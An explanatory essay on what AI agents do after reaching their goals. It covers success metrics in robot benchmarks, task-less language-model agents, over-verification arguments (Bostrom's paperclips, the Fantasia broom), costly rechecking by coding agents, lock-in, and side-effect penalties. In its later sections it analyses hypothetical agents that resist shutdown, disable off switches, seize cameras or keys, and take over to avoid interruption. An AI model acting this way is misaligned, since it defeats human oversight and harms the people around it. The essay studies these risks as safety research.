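Whether anyone notices what a robot does after success depends on how they score it. ManiSkill is a robot simulator that many researchers use for training and testing. According to ManiSkill's *Setup* guide, users can choose whether a training episode restarts when the robot succeeds. For evaluation, the guide recommends letting every episode run to its full length and recording two scores:

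- **success_once** is the share of episodes in which the robot succeeded at any point;
- **success_at_end** is the share in which the task was successful at the final step.

The first score tests the achievement goal (F p). The second tests whether p is true at the last moment, which is equivalent to both FG p and GF p on a finite history. On the gate's log, the two scores would differ if the episode ended on day 4.

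*Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. The table shows the results for seven ManiSkill tasks without the paper's own method.

| Task | PPO, once | PPO, at end | SAC, once | SAC, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 99.2% | 41.6% | 99.0% | 92.4% |
| Push a cube | 100% | 51.0% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
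| Pull a cube | 99.3% | 41.2% | 99.2% | 93.1% |
| Lift a peg upright | 99.3% | 25.0% | 88.1% | 75.3% |
| Stack two cubes | 65.2% | 29.1% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Place a sphere | 82.6% | 82.6% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| Pull a cube with a tool | 29.4% | 29.3% | 65.3% | 60.3% |

Every episode that is successful at the end also counts as successful once, so the gap between the two scores is the share of episodes in which the robot succeeded but was no longer successful at the end. For picking up a cube with PPO, that share is 57.6%.

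Some of these losses are easy to understand. A robot has to keep holding a cube in the air, whereas a sphere tends to stay where it is put. The losses in pushing are more surprising because a cube on a table rarely moves by itself, so the robot probably moved it back out of the target area in about half of the PPO episodes. SAC lost far fewer successes on the same task, so the task doesn't make these losses unavoidable. The scores alone can't show whether the PPO policies drifted because their training hadn't covered the time after success or for some other reason.

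The choice of score can reverse a comparison. Xu and colleagues' method selects a better grasp and identifies whether the grasp or the later movement caused each failure. With PPO, it lowered success_once for picking up a cube from 99.2% to 91.2% but raised success_at_end from 41.6% to 80.4%. Success_once also fell and success_at_end also rose for pushing, pulling and lifting the peg.

Many researchers look mainly at whether an agent succeeds at any point. RLinf's *RL with ManiSkill Benchmark*, a guide to a training framework, recommends monitoring the success_once score. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robot learning from video, counts lifting an object as a success even if the lift is brief, and notes that this follows earlier work. In *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests language-model agents that control robots, a success still counts if the robot later undoes it. According to *Benchmarking Massively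 Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), the original Meta-World benchmark also counts success at any point.

Other experiments end before they can show what an agent does once its goal is satisfied. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) ends each episode at the first success. To succeed at opening a drawer or door, the robot must keep it open for three consecutive control steps. At 80 steps per second, that is less than 0.04 seconds, so success is little evidence of whether the drawer or door stays open.

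Some earlier work defines success more strictly. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) defines it as meeting the goal at the end of the episode, because a robot pushing a cube is much more likely to move it through the target by accident than to hold it there. The paper also reports the fraction of time steps at which the goal is met, which would be 60% for the gate's log. In Xu and colleagues' trials with a real robot, a stack of cubes counts as a success only if it is still standing after the robot has let go.

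For a task like ringing a doorbell, success at any point (success_once) is the right score. If the operator wants a lasting result, success_once overstates how well the robot does, and success_at_end is more accurate. But success_at_end can still miss a lapse in the middle of an episode, and it doesn't measure what the robot would do a minute after the episode ends.

### Language models without a task

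A language model has no list of action values to compare, but its training also gives it habits. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models as agents without giving them a task, three times each for ten cycles. After each cycle, the runtime restarted the model with its last response as a note to itself. The agent could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It could not act on anything else.

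The instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". None of the 18 agents stayed idle. Szeider sorted their activities into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3 runs), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) | Designed a search algorithm based on ant trails |
| Experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) | Predicted its own next action and got it wrong |
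| Philosophy about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) | Applied the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about identity, to itself |

In the ant project, an o3 agent proposed adding "negative pheromones" to steer the search away from bad routes. It analysed a small mathematical model, wrote a simulation it could not run, and then found four bugs by tracing through the code. In the prediction experiment, a Gemini agent wrote that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it first read its stored notes, then redesigned the experiment to predict only the type of action.

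The patterns depended strongly on the model. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects and all three Opus runs produced philosophy, while Grok's three runs fell into three different patterns. Szeider attributes the differences to training and model design, and does not claim that the models are self-aware. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session.

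This is some evidence that a model falls back on its habits when nobody gives it a task. It is weaker evidence that models prefer activity to rest, because the prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and requires it to choose what to explore. An agent that wrote "nothing to do" ten times would have been ignoring its instructions. The agents also had no way to end the run early. In a fairer test, the model would be told that doing nothing is acceptable and would have a tool for ending the run.

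The sample is also small, with three runs per model over only ten cycles. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The prompt shows even less about agents that have finished a task. Szeider's agents started with an almost empty record and an invitation to choose a subject. A language model that has just closed the flood gate still has the original instruction, the sensor reading and its calls to the motor in its record, so it is more likely to write about the gate than about the Ship of Theseus.

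The behavior of coding and desktop agents after success suggests the same. The bug-fixing agents that Cim and colleagues studied, and the agent that kept adding sheets to an Excel file, continued their original task and did not invent a new one. They were not certain that they had finished, so their extra work may have come from doubt rather than indifference.

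## Why might an agent keep working on a goal it has already achieved?

An agent that is certain it has closed the gate has no reason to prefer one action to another, but a little doubt gives it a reason to keep working. Suppose that on the morning of day 3 the agent is only 99% sure that the gate closed on day 2, because the sensor could have jammed or the log could be wrong. If the gate never closed, the achievement goal (F p) is still unmet, so the agent can improve its chances of meeting the goal by checking again and running the motor if the gate is open.

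An agent might keep working on a goal it has already achieved to become surer that it really did achieve it, which is called over-verification. Several writers on AI safety have argued that a capable enough agent would never stop doing this, and would use more and more resources for it.

### The argument and its examples

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility is 1 if p has come true and 0 otherwise.
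2. The agent is never completely certain that p came true.
3. Some further effort always raises the probability of success, if only slightly.
4. Nothing else that the agent values outweighs this gain.

If all four are true, carrying on is always worth more than stopping, so the agent never stops.

An agent might keep working to check that it has achieved its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early example in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to test whether there are 32 and whether they meet the specification, and correct any fault. It can then run more batches of tests. Each batch is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources to test with. The footnote supports a broader claim in the paper, that agents with very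 different goals, some of them modest, could have reason to acquire resources without limit.

In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an agent with the goal of making a million paperclips makes extra ones in case it has somehow fallen short. John Danaher explains in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that an acceptable range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips, wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could still doubt that it had reached the range. Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it might have failed. Danaher is unsure what to make of this, since it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility has to be before one can ignore it.

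The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* treats the broom as an expected-utility maximiser with this utility function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise.

The goal looks limited. It concerns one cauldron and a short period, and no outcome scores higher than a full cauldron. But the broom's cameras or memory might be faulty, so the probability of success stays below 1, and another bucket of water raises it slightly. There can then be an unending series of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

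E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

where E[U | π] is the expected utility of policy π. The broom therefore exerts as much effort as it can. The deadline ends the pouring but doesn't limit how much water the broom can pour before then.

Nate Soares uses the same broom in his 2017 talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. The broom's score can't exceed 1, however many buckets it carries. But it maximises its expected score, which it can always push a little closer to 1. Even when the probability that the cauldron is full reaches 99.9%, the broom will use any spare resources to raise it, perhaps in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

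### What a recheck is worth

Suppose the probability that the gate has closed is 0.99, and each recheck halves the remaining chance of failure. The first recheck raises the probability of success by 0.005, the second by 0.0025, and the nth by 0.01/2ⁿ. The gains shrink fast, but none is zero. If rechecking has no downside, any plan to stop after a fixed number of checks is worse than a plan with one more, so the best policy is to check forever.

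If each check has a cost, the agent stops when the next gain would be smaller than the cost.

| Cost of one check | Checks before stopping | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | About 1 in 820,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 23 | About 1 in 840 million |
| 0 | Never stops | Falls towards zero |

If each check carries a penalty of 0.000001, the agent stops after the 13th check, which gains 0.0000012, because the 14th would gain only 0.0000006. Reducing the penalty a thousandfold adds only ten more checks. The agent in this example therefore keeps checking forever only if the penalty is exactly zero.

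Less effective checks make the process longer. If each check removes only 1% of the remaining chance of failure, an agent penalized 0.000001 per check still stops after 459 checks, when the chance of failure is about 1 in 10,000.

These figures assume that the agent repairs what it finds. Checking the gate doesn't by itself make it more likely to be closed. Suppose a check detects half of all failures and never raises a false alarm. It has a 0.5% chance of revealing a failure, which would drop the agent's confidence to zero. Otherwise the agent's confidence rises from 99% to about 99.5%, and the average over both outcomes is still 99%. The gain of 0.005 comes from cases where the agent finds the gate open and closes it.

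Bostrom mentions corrective action in the paperclip footnote, and he explains why it matters in another note in the same paper. In formal models, information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing. If the motor has burnt out and nobody can turn the crank, the gate agent gains nothing by finding out whether it succeeded on day 2.

If an agent valued its own confidence that the gate is closed, rather than the closed gate itself, it would have a different reason to check. But a participant in *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum discussion of the 32 paperclips, warns that such an agent might raise its confidence by tampering with itself.

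An agent can sometimes put more effort into a goal without checking whether it has already achieved it. The gate agent can run the motor again without looking, just as the broom can add another bucket. Another participant expects the paperclip agent to make more than 32 paperclips, because redundancy helps. If the goal is exactly 32, extra paperclips would spoil the result, so the agent has to recount instead.

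### Can the agent become certain?

The premise that an agent can never be certain comes from probability theory. An agent that is 99% sure the gate closed has odds of 99 to 1. A reassuring result from the check above is twice as likely if the gate closed as if it didn't, so it doubles the odds to 198 to 1. Another reassuring result raises them to 396 to 1. A probability of exactly 1 would require infinite odds, which no finite number of doublings can produce. Arbital cites Cromwell's rule, the principle that one should never assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim about the world.

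One commenter on the forum puzzle extends the argument to arithmetic. An agent asked for ten decimal places of pi might also keep checking, because it can doubt its own calculation.

Real programs often break Cromwell's rule. In most of the BDI languages described earlier, an agent either believes that the gate is closed or doesn't, with nothing in between. Even a program that uses probabilities has limited precision, and the standard 64-bit number format can't distinguish 1 from a number extremely close to it. If the program stores the probability of success in this format, the value rounds to exactly 1 after the original 1% doubt has been halved 48 times, and further checks then have no value in the program's own calculation. A program that stores the probability of failure instead can keep going for much longer, so the rounding is an accident of design and a poor safeguard.

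A participant called royf raises a different difficulty. Paperclips differ, so a machine that recognises them has to tolerate variation. After it has taken a few pictures, its main uncertainty is whether these objects are what the user meant by paperclips, rather than whether it can see them clearly. More pictures can't resolve that, so any reasonable machine would ask the user.

This is a good objection to endless counting, but it doesn't end the uncertainty. Another participant replies that the machine can ask the user and then do other things too, because the user's answer doesn't bring its confidence to 1 either.

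### Does more effort always help?

The calculation above also assumes that each check is as informative as the last. Rereading a jammed sensor gives the agent no new information, so it needs new sources of evidence, perhaps a camera, and later a second camera to check the first. In Bostrom's examples, this is why an agent with doubts about its paperclips seeks more resources.

Extra effort can also do harm. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents that alternate between checking a plan and repairing it. When both steps are unreliable, repairs can damage correct plans, and the checker may accept more and more plans while fewer of them are valid. Their stopping rule estimates whether another repair would help or harm on balance, and ends the process if it would harm. In a stress test based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,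 the rule made an average of 0.72 rounds of repairs and raised the share of valid final results by 60.6 percentage points compared with always making five.

If each round of rework does even a little damage, repeating it can improve the work only up to a limit. Suppose an agent's work is correct with probability 0.99, and each round repairs half of the faulty results but breaks 0.2% of the correct ones. The first round raises the probability to about 0.993. Further rounds bring it closer to 0.996 but never past that, because at that level each round breaks as much as it repairs. An agent that started at 0.998 would make its work worse with the first round.

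An ideal agent can avoid this trap by ignoring an alarm it doesn't trust. As Bostrom notes, information never has negative value in the standard formal model, because the agent can always act as if it hadn't received it. Damage from repairs therefore suggests that real agents gain less from persistence than the argument assumes, but it doesn't show that an ideal agent runs out of useful things to do.

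It also doesn't fully apply to F p. If the gate closed on day 2, no later accident can change the fact that it closed, whereas correct software has to stay correct until the agent submits it. A botched check can reduce the agent's chance of achieving F p only if the gate has never closed, for example by breaking the motor the agent still needs to close it.

### Costs and competing aims

The easiest premise to reject is that nothing outweighs the gain from further testing. Bostrom states this as a condition, so the paperclip agent keeps testing only if doing so has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence* adds two exceptions, which are agents with a special kind of motivation and agents whose goals penalise very wide effects on the world.

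Bostrom nevertheless expects that a very advanced agent will need little effort to acquire more resources. Once it can build probes that copy themselves, it can collect resources across space using little more than it took to build the first probe. Continuing could then be worthwhile even at steeply declining returns. An agent without such technology, or one with equally powerful rivals, may find that further resources take more to acquire than they are worth. Bostrom's prediction of endless checking is therefore about agents in unusually favourable circumstances.

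A check that uses few resources is still different from one that uses none, as the calculation with 23 checks shows. The resources also have to matter to the agent. If its utility depends only on p, the electricity bill gives the operator a reason to limit checking, but not the agent. Discounting also does little to limit checking, although it gives the agent a reason to close the gate early. If the gate has already closed, the agent loses nothing by spending time on checking, and if it hasn't, the agent has a reason to check sooner.

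One participant in the termination puzzle therefore suggests building a penalty for using resources into the agent's goal. The penalty should also apply to any other agents it creates, since otherwise the agent could have them do the checking without penalty.

Soares lists some of the harms that Mickey left out of the broom's utility function. A flooded workshop might count for −10, and somebody's death for −1,000,000. With the flood penalty, a bucket that raises the probability of a full cauldron by 0.0005 is worth pouring only if it raises the probability of a flood by less than 0.00005, so the broom would stop long before the water reached the stairs. But Soares's list ends with "and a whole lot more", and if an operator forgets an item, the broom has no reason to avoid that kind of damage.

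Delay alone can be enough reason for an agent to limit how much it checks before acting. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models a robot that asks a person which of two goals to pursue. The person gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1. The robot acts once it has received the same answer k times in a row, and starts again if the answers in a round conflict. Each question takes time, and the person values results less the later they come.

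With a discount factor of 0.99 per question, acting on one answer has a value of 0.891, requiring two answers 0.964, and requiring three 0.958, so the best policy is to ask for confirmation once and then act. The best number of answers rises to three at a discount factor of 0.999 and four at 0.9999. As the discount factor approaches 1, this number grows slowly but without limit.

Other aims limit checking in the same way. Suppose the gate agent can do one thing a day and gains 0.002 for each day it spends counting boats. Ignoring discounting, it checks the gate twice and then counts boats from then on, because a third check would gain it only 0.00125. The same trivial interest would distract a fully satisfied agent from the gate, but here it usefully stops the agent from checking further.

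This works only while there are boats to count, so the agent goes back to checking when the river traffic stops for the winter. The second goal must also be one that the agent can keep making progress on. If its other goals are to pump the streets dry and to post a letter, the agent can finish all three, doubt that it has finished them, and spend the rest of its time rechecking them in turn.

### Risks on both sides

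Drastic checking could also provoke people into stopping the agent. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant argues that an agent would respect property rights for a long time because people would want to switch it off if it didn't. Another replies that this restraint might last only until the agent is strong enough to overcome resistance.

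The group also considered the instruction to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world. One reply is that the agent has to make the paperclips first, and people nearby might interrupt it while it works. If the agent thinks an interruption is more likely than a failed attempt to take over the planet, it takes over first. Much later, it makes exactly ten paperclips in a heavily defended factory whose design it has checked many times, and then everything shuts down.

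The participant who tells this story admits that the probabilities could be different. An attempted takeover seems much more dangerous to the agent than making ten paperclips quickly while nobody objects, and that risk is probably a strong reason for a weak agent to hold back. The story still shows that the comparison depends on the agent's abilities, and that telling the agent to stop afterwards doesn't affect what it does beforehand.

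### Do real agents maximise in this way?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines a simple argument that highly capable AI systems would behave as if they maximised expected utility. Even if they would, it doesn't follow that they would keep checking excessively whether they had achieved their goals. An agent that dislikes using electricity can also maximise expected utility, and it stops after a few checks. The argument for excessive checking applies only to a maximiser whose utility depends solely on whether its goal is achieved.

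Several members of the reading group doubt that anyone would build such an agent. They point out that people usually choose an option that is good enough and then turn to the next problem, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. People also have many goals and recognize that getting information takes effort. One member objects, "No one would pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive maximizer." Another replies that human minds are the untidy result of natural selection, and that a designer who starts from scratch could give a machine a single utility function, which is possible but not necessarily likely.

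An agent can also stop without being certain. The termination puzzle includes the case where the agent's goal is to be sure to degree p, a probability below 1. The proposed solution is that the agent only has to be that confident and doesn't have to know that it is, so it doesn't have to verify that it is sure enough, verify that verification, and so on. If its program contains a line that halts it above some level of confidence, it halts once its confidence passes that level.

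One participant objects that an agent able to rewrite its own program might delete the line that tells it to stop, because stopping lowers its expected utility. This is a serious problem for an agent that is otherwise a pure maximiser, but it gives no reason to expect an agent that never maximised anything to delete that line. For example, Claude Code's goal command ends when a second model returns "met", however much doubt remains about whether the goal was achieved.

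Today's coding agents often recheck their work. When Yang and colleagues asked an agent at its first passing test whether it wanted to submit its patch, it said yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. The patch was already correct in 61–72% of the cases where the agent carried on. That left roughly a one-in-three chance that the patch was wrong, which is a good reason to keep working. The result is little evidence of how an agent would act if that chance were one in a million.

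The successful runs that Cim and colleagues measured all ended because the agent chose to stop, but until then each extra step made the next one more expensive. Between the first correct patch and the end of the run, the text that the model had to process grew by 30% for Qwen3-Coder and 78% for Laguna-XS.2 on the 500-task benchmark. The operator pays for this, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the agents were weighing the cost against a higher probability of having achieved the goal.

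How much an agent checks its work depends partly on how the user words the request. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, gave agents 24 programming tasks with different instructions. Wording that demanded unusual certainty made all six open models tested recheck facts they had already settled. The agents typically made 1.75 more tool calls after succeeding, and their success rate did not improve. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing set of tests six times.

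Weinberger and Hozez also had a model rate 2,801 runs for redundant checking. The 213 runs with the most redundant checking had a median cost 18 times that of runs with none, and they were no more successful. The runs also differed in other ways, so the extra checks may not account for the whole difference in cost.

Verification is often useful. Weinberger and Hozez found that on an ambiguous task, three of five runs failed when agents were told to be efficient and stop early, because the agents didn't read a file that contained the requirements. None of the five runs with the ordinary instruction failed. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports modest average gains on coding benchmarks when agents were told to verify their work, either at the start or during the run. The gains varied by model, and the agents produced no more text than before. The study also supports having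 an independent reviewer check the work.

Coding agents mildly over-verify. They keep checking results that are already correct, and they check more when a user asks for certainty. The argument predicts that an agent will keep going because every tiny gain in probability is worth having, but the experiments don't show this.

### Why achievement goals are especially exposed

A goal of the form F p ("eventually p"), such as closing a gate, is satisfied for good once p has been true. But the agent's confidence that the gate has closed can approach 1 without reaching it. After the gate closes, a pure maximiser can gain only by reducing the chance that it is mistaken, so it puts all its remaining effort into that.

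An agent that over-verifies F p keeps returning to a single event on day 2 that can no longer change. With the other forms of the goal, the agent's attention goes elsewhere. An agent with the maintenance goal (G p) gains nothing by investigating whether the gate was open last night, because it can't repair a past lapse. An agent with the reach-and-hold goal (FG p) or the restoration goal (GF p) has to keep checking the gate, but this is ordinary monitoring, since each check can reveal a real change, such as a surge having just opened it.

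F p also gives the agent very little reason to avoid risk. Suppose the agent sees a one-in-a-million chance that the gate didn't close on day 2, and it has run out of harmless checks. It could still take control of the river authority's cameras, with a 10% chance that the authority switches it off before it can repair anything. If the gate did close, the agent loses nothing by being switched off, since the goal is already satisfied. If the gate didn't close, the agent has a 90% chance of finding out and closing it. The plan therefore has an expected gain of 0.0000009, and the agent carries it out because it values nothing else.

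An agent that receives one unit of reward for every day the gate is closed would refuse and leave the cameras alone, because it has future reward to lose. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gate that stays closed is worth about 10 units to it. If the gate would be open half the time without the agent, a 10% chance of being switched off lowers its expected reward by about 0.5. Correcting a one-in-a-million error about the gate's present state raises expected reward by at most 0.00001. The same future reward could, however, give the agent other reasons for drastic action.

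## Why would an agent make a state impossible to undo?

An agent that welds the flood gate shut no longer has to guard it. Welding is an example of lock-in, which means making a state hard or impossible for anyone to undo. Whether the agent has a reason to do this depends mostly on how future lapses count under its goal.

### Guarding or sealing the gate

Suppose the gate is closed and the agent has two options. If it guards the gate, the gate opens with probability 0.001 each day, and the agent closes it again the next day. If it seals the gate, the seal works with probability 0.95, and the gate never opens again. Otherwise the attempt wrecks the gate, which then stays open forever.

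The table gives the probability that each option satisfies the goal. The last row gives total discounted reward instead.

| Goal | Guard | Seal | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| F p | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| G p | 0 | 0.95 | Seal |
| FG p | 0 | 0.95 | Seal |
| GF p | 1 | 0.95 | Guard |
| G p for 30 days | 0.970 | 0.95 | Guard |
| G p for a year | 0.694 | 0.95 | Seal |
| One unit of reward per closed day, discount factor 0.99 | 99.9 | 95 | Guard |

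An agent with the achievement goal (F p) is indifferent because its goal is already satisfied. The maintenance goal (G p) allows no lapses, and a guarded gate has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of lasting n days without one. This probability falls below 0.95 on day 52 and approaches zero as n grows. The reach-and-hold goal (FG p) allows lapses only if they eventually stop, but a guarded gate keeps reopening about once every 1,000 days. The restoration goal (GF p) is satisfied as long as the agent repairs every lapse.

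An agent has a strong reason to seal the gate if any lapse after some point would make its goal fail. For an agent with the goal G p, a gate that is open for one day in a thousand years is as bad as a gate that is never closed. The agent would therefore prefer sealing to guarding even if the seal worked only one time in a hundred (a 0.01 chance of success against 0), although sealing would almost certainly leave the town with a wrecked gate.

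An agent with the daily reward loses very little when the gate is open for a day, so it prefers sealing only if the seal is much more reliable, working more than about 99.9% of the time. This agent can also have a reason for lock-in, but a 5% risk of losing the gate is too high.

G p and FG p differ in when the agent should act. With G p, every day of delay risks a lapse. If testing the seal first could raise its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99, the tests would be worth at most 41 days of delay. With FG p, the agent could test for years without reducing its chance of satisfying the goal. But it has no reason to seal the gate today rather than tomorrow, and if it puts the job off every day, it never satisfies its goal.

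### States an agent never has to leave

The gate example is a case of a general result about Markov decision processes, which are models where the agent's next state depends only on its present state and action, usually with some randomness. With finitely many states and actions, the best chance of keeping p true forever equals the best chance of reaching a set of p-states where the agent can stay for certain. For G p, p must also hold on the way there. The result comes from Luca de Alfaro's work in the 1990s and appears in Baier and Katoen's textbook *Principles of Model Checking*.

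The sets that matter are called end components. *Of Cores* (2019) defines an end component as a set of states together with some of the actions available in them. Those actions never lead out of the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other.

The result holds because if an agent keeps returning to a state and taking an action that has a fixed chance of leading to a lapse, however small, a lapse eventually happens with probability 1. The agent can avoid lapses forever only if it eventually stops taking actions that carry this risk.

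The gate needs four states:

| State | Is the gate closed? | Actions and results |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Yes | Guard: Guarded (0.999) or Open (0.001). Seal: Sealed (0.95) or Wrecked (0.05) |
| Open | No | Repair: Guarded (1) |
| Sealed | Yes | Wait: Sealed (1) |
| Wrecked | No | Wait: Wrecked (1) |

For G p, the calculation works backwards from the states that are safe forever:

1. Start with the closed states, Guarded and Sealed.
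2. Remove any state in which every action might lead out of the set. This removes Guarded, because guarding can lead to Open and sealing can lead to Wrecked. Only Sealed is left, and the agent can stay there for certain.
3. Give Sealed the value 1. Give Open and Wrecked the value 0, because the goal has failed there. Give Guarded a provisional value v = 0.
4. Replace v with the larger of 0.999v (guard) and 0.95 (seal), and repeat until it stops changing. The first round gives 0.95. In the second round, guarding is worth only 0.949, so v stays at 0.95.

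For FG p, Open has the same value as Guarded, since the agent can repair the gate and carry on. The rule becomes v = max(v, 0.95). Applying it repeatedly from v = 0 gives the right answer, 0.95, but v = 1 also solves the equation, so a program that started from 1 would return 1, which wrongly implies that guarding always works. Programs that check such models can avoid such errors by finding the maximal end components first. *Efficient formally verified maximal end component decomposition* gives the first machine-checked proof that an algorithm for finding them is correct.

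For GF p, the end component needs at least one closed state. Guarded and Open form such a component if the agent guards and repairs, so the agent can already satisfy GF p.

An agent has no reason to seal the gate if a removable brace is certain to hold it closed. The agent could keep the brace on and stay in Guarded forever. This would satisfy G p with probability 1, which is better than a permanent seal that might fail.

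### People as a source of lapses

Suppose the gate's daily 0.001 risk of being opened comes equally from the river and the boatman, who has a key. An agent that must keep the gate closed for a year can raise its chance of success from 0.694 to 0.833 by taking the boatman's key. If the goal has no end date, taking the key isn't enough, because the river will eventually open the gate.

Anyone who can switch the agent off can also cause lapses, which can change what an agent with GF p prefers. Suppose there is a fixed chance each day, however small, that the operator switches the agent off for good, and nobody else repairs the gate. The agent is then certain to be switched off eventually, and the next lapse after that will be permanent. Guarding therefore satisfies GF p with probability 0, while sealing still satisfies it with probability 0.95. Disabling the switch and continuing to guard would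 be better still if the agent could do so with a chance of success above 0.95.

The agent loses this reason if a reliable human crew would take over the repairs, because GF p doesn't require the agent to make them itself. The daily reward also changes less. With a 0.001 chance of being switched off each day and no human crew, guarding is worth about 99.1, still more than the 95 from sealing.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues more generally that an agent whose goal extends into the future usually has a reason to stay in existence, because it can then help achieve the goal. It also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed. In the gate example, an operator could cause a lapse either by switching the agent off or by giving it a different goal. Bostrom adds that a software agent need not care about surviving in any particular machine. If the gate agent had installed a reliable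 copy of itself, it could let the operator switch off the original.

Bostrom also imagines a superintelligence that cares only about a small region of space, such as its home planet. It would still have a reason to gather resources from elsewhere, partly to keep strengthening the defences around that region, perhaps without end. Bostrom notes in a footnote that humans might be among the threats it would defend against.

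Instead of sealing the gate, an agent could keep reducing the risk forever, a case the result for finite models doesn't cover. If the gate agent can halve the daily risk every day, from 0.001 to 0.0005 and so on, the risks add up to 0.002, so the gate has at least a 0.998 chance of never opening. This is better than the seal, but the agent has to keep strengthening its defences. If it stopped at any fixed level of risk above zero, a lapse would again be certain eventually.

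### When protecting the present means interfering

Researchers studying side effects, which are unnecessary changes an agent makes while doing its task, have had to deal with the problem of agents preventing other people from changing the world. One natural way to reduce side effects is to penalise the agent if the world no longer resembles its starting state, but this gives the agent something like a maintenance goal for everything around it.

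In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested such penalties in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to walk to a certain square, and it can get there equally fast without touching the dish. With two of the three penalties for departing from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

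Each penalty compares the current state with a baseline state. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d,

where r is the reward for its task, d measures how far the current state departs from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. One choice for d is relative reachability. This measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state than it would be from the baseline, averaged over all states. It counts only losses.

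Sealing the flood gate scores badly on this measure. From Guarded, the agent can reach Guarded and Open with probability 1, Sealed with probability 0.95, and Wrecked with probability 0.05. From Sealed, it can reach only Sealed. Without discounting, the losses are 1 for Guarded, 1 for Open, 0 for Sealed and 0.05 for Wrecked, which average about 0.51. A large enough β would give the agent a reason to leave the gate unsealed.

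The choice of baseline determines whether the agent interferes with others. Krakovna and colleagues tried replacing the starting state as the baseline with the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The agent then left the sushi alone, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But in another grid world, where the agent was rewarded for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction, some versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back so that the world would again match the baseline. A gate agent with such a penalty might close the gate, collect its reward, and reopen the gate.

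A third baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its most recent step. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both problems.

When the baseline was a world in which the agent did nothing, the agent disabled its off switch if the penalty counted only losses of ability, but not if it also counted gains. This makes sense because staying switched on increases what an agent can do. However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making useful changes.

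Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally defined interference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. To test for an incentive to interfere, they set the reward for the current task to zero. The agent has such an incentive if some other policy then earns more of the extra reward than a default policy such as doing nothing.

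A model with two states shows how easily this happens. By default, the sushi moves from state 0 (on the belt) to state 1 (eaten), and it can't return. If F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the future task requires each state, the agent has an incentive to keep the sushi on the belt whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) F(1),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the agent leaves the sushi alone only if the future task is at least 100 times as likely to require state 1. Keeping the sushi uneaten leaves both tasks possible, while letting the person eat it rules one out.

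To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has followed the default policy from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that both agents could complete it, so it gains nothing by saving the sushi. They prove that this removes the incentive in worlds without randomness. The table shows how often each unwanted behaviour occurred per episode when they calculated the extra reward exactly.

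| Extra reward for | Sushi taken off the belt | Vase broken | Box pushed into a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Being able to return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Being able to do future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Being able to do future tasks possible by default | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a neural network estimated the extra reward, the default policy reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The network was less reliable at preventing side effects, and the agent broke an average of 0.12 vases and cornered 0.22 boxes per episode.

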